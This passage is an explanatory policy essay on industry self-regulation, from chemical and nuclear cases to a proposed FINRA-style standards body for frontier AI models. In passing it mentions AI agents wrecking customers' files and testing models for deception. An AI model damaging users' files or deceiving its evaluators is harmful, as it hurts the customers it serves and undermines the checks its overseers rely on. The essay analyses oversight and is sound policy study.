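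A programme without penalties can attract poor performers because they have the most to gain from it, a problem economists call *adverse selection*. Suppose outsiders know which companies have signed a code but cannot tell a clean company from a dirty one. The dirty company is more likely to have an accident, and if it does, it can cite the code as proof that it followed accepted practice. If nobody checks, signing takes very little effort. Companies may also relax once they have joined and the pressure on them has eased, which is called *moral hazard*.

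Later studies disagree about whether voluntary programmes work. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) re-examined Responsible Care using 3,278 plants and methods meant to account for the fact that companies chose whether to join. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list both this study and King and Lenox's among those that found such programmes counter-productive, but they also cite research that found them effective. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that Responsible Care appeared to reduce accidents.

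One possible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, a voluntary AI programme would probably do more to stop agents from wrecking customers' files than to stop criminals from using a model against strangers.

*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory in 2005, sixteen years after the programme began. King's later Tuck School of Business article, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, says that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with helping to improve the programme.

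### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran America's nuclear plants responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams to inspect the plants and tells their owners what to fix. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

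INPO had several advantages over Responsible Care. It dealt with fewer companies, and government regulation limited the competition between them, so a company that spent more on safety was less likely to lose business to a careless rival. INPO could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice shown the NRC its private assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC had ordered a shutdown. The industry's own insurer added to the pressure by requiring plant owners to belong to INPO.

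INPO rarely had to call on the NRC, because plant owners knew that it could. The penalty in the two-company game works the same way. If it is large enough, neither company incurs it. But the NRC was also regulating the same plants directly, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused. Its record shows that an industry can inspect itself well alongside a strong regulator, but gives little evidence about whether it could do so without one.

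### When do companies keep such promises?

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied a sample of American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to learn when those that had promised to police themselves did so. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and if they had promised without an explicit threat of penalties. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to do so.

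One explanation for why close supervision helps and explicit threats do not is that a company that makes a promise under threat mainly wants the threat to go away, and the promise may be enough to achieve that. Inspectors, by contrast, keep coming after the company has signed. With no government inspections to hold them to the White House accord, AI companies may be less likely to keep their promises if they signed partly to head off a law.

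The finding about poor records is also discouraging for AI, since the companies that most need to improve are the least likely to do so because of a promise. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

### Does AI meet the same conditions?

Four conditions that help self-regulation recur in these cases: few participants have to cooperate, one participant's failure damages all of them, somebody checks what they do, and an outsider can penalise them.

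| Case | Few participants | Shared damage | Inspection | Outside penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Fission papers, 1940 | Yes | Yes | Yes, before printing | No, but editors could refuse a paper |
| Recombinant DNA | Fairly few at first | Yes | By the funder, from 1976 | Loss of grants |
| Responsible Care | No | Yes | Not until 2005 | No |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Shutdown by the regulator |

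Shared damage gives people a reason to start cooperating, but it was present in all five attempts, so it cannot explain why some worked and others didn't. In the two that failed, the 1939 plan and the early years of Responsible Care, nobody could check what participants were doing and stop them. Five attempts are too few to prove that this kind of oversight is necessary, and the biologists' moratorium held for seven months without inspections or penalties. But the moratorium was easier to keep because it was short and involved a small field with little money at stake.

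AI partly meets the first condition. Only a handful of companies can build the most capable models, and six signed the White House accord. But open-weight models, unlike nuclear reactors, can be downloaded, and they have been matching closed models within months. Chinese developers are also outside the American arrangements, and Joliot's refusal shows that one capable laboratory outside an agreement can undermine it.

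Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Similarly, a catastrophic attack using one company's AI model could lead to strict laws for all AI developers. But a lesser failure may only send that company's customers to a rival, who would then have little reason to help prevent it.

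King and Lenox add that chemical companies were protecting a shared reputation, unlike fishermen who cooperate to protect the fish they depend on. An association can defend a reputation by changing public opinion without reducing pollution, and AI companies could respond to public alarm the same way.

Inspection of AI companies has barely begun. King and Lenox could measure Responsible Care's effect only because a law required factories to report their emissions, and they say a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI companies publish no comparable record of dangerous incidents and near misses. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the auditors promised under the accord, may provide some of this information.

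BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) argues that letting the government examine models before release, as the June executive order invites companies to do, is not self-regulation, because accountability also requires standards, independent evaluation and a way to compare a company's conduct with its promises. The organization runs self-regulation schemes for other industries, so it has an interest in the argument, but history supports it. Miranda Bogen told Rubio-Licht that outside assessments had proved limited "time and again" in other fields, including finance and aviation.

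AI self-regulation in the United States most clearly lacks an outside penalty. No federal agency can shut down a dangerous model the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut down a reactor, and the White House accord carries no penalty. King and Lenox suggest that the press and campaign groups can also act as "informed outsiders". Both did so with Grok's pictures and Meta's chatbot rules.

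### A FINRA for AI

In July 2026, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (Hassabis, 2026) proposed an American standards body for frontier models. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices stockbrokers and is paid for by the securities industry. A week later, *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that support for the idea was growing. By then the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026).

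The new body would define frontier models by their scores on a set of benchmarks. At first, developers would voluntarily share these models up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies to test them for dangers such as hacking, biological threats and deception. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Less capable models would be exempt. Hassabis told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), that he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year.

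The proposal has several strengths. Companies could pay for the experts and computing power that government agencies often struggle to afford, and the body could update its tests every few months. It would cover open-weight and foreign models as well as closed American ones. Companies might train their models to pass tests they helped design, so Hassabis wants the body to eventually write its own secret tests.

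The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokers, works because federal law backs it. Securities law generally requires a firm that sells securities to the public to join, so brokers cannot avoid the rules by leaving. FINRA can fine its members or expel them, and expulsion takes away most of a broker's business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA, approves its rules and can overturn its penalties, so FINRA cannot quietly weaken the rules to please its members.

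Hassabis wants federal oversight for his body too, but in its first stage membership would be voluntary and there would be no penalties. In those respects it would resemble Responsible Care, though with better inspections. A developer could decline to join, or could submit a model, fail the tests and release it anyway. Hassabis expects the title of "Frontier Lab" to carry "significant prestige", but a company would earn it by building a capable enough model, whether or not the model was safe. Responsible Care had a similar weakness, because companies could hold a respectable label without good conduct.

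Amodei wants a federal agency, modelled on the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a model's release from the first day, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). Hassabis would start with a voluntary trial. This would help improve the tests for dangerous capabilities, which are still unreliable, before they have legal force and a bad test could block safe models and approve dangerous ones. The risk is that the trial never ends, since the companies would already have the prestige and the government could say that the industry was dealing with the problem.

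Hassabis says formal rules could follow "quickly" once the tests work. He also suggests the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. Without legal backing, such a slowdown could raise the antitrust problem that Felstead describes, and the body could not make a developer take part.
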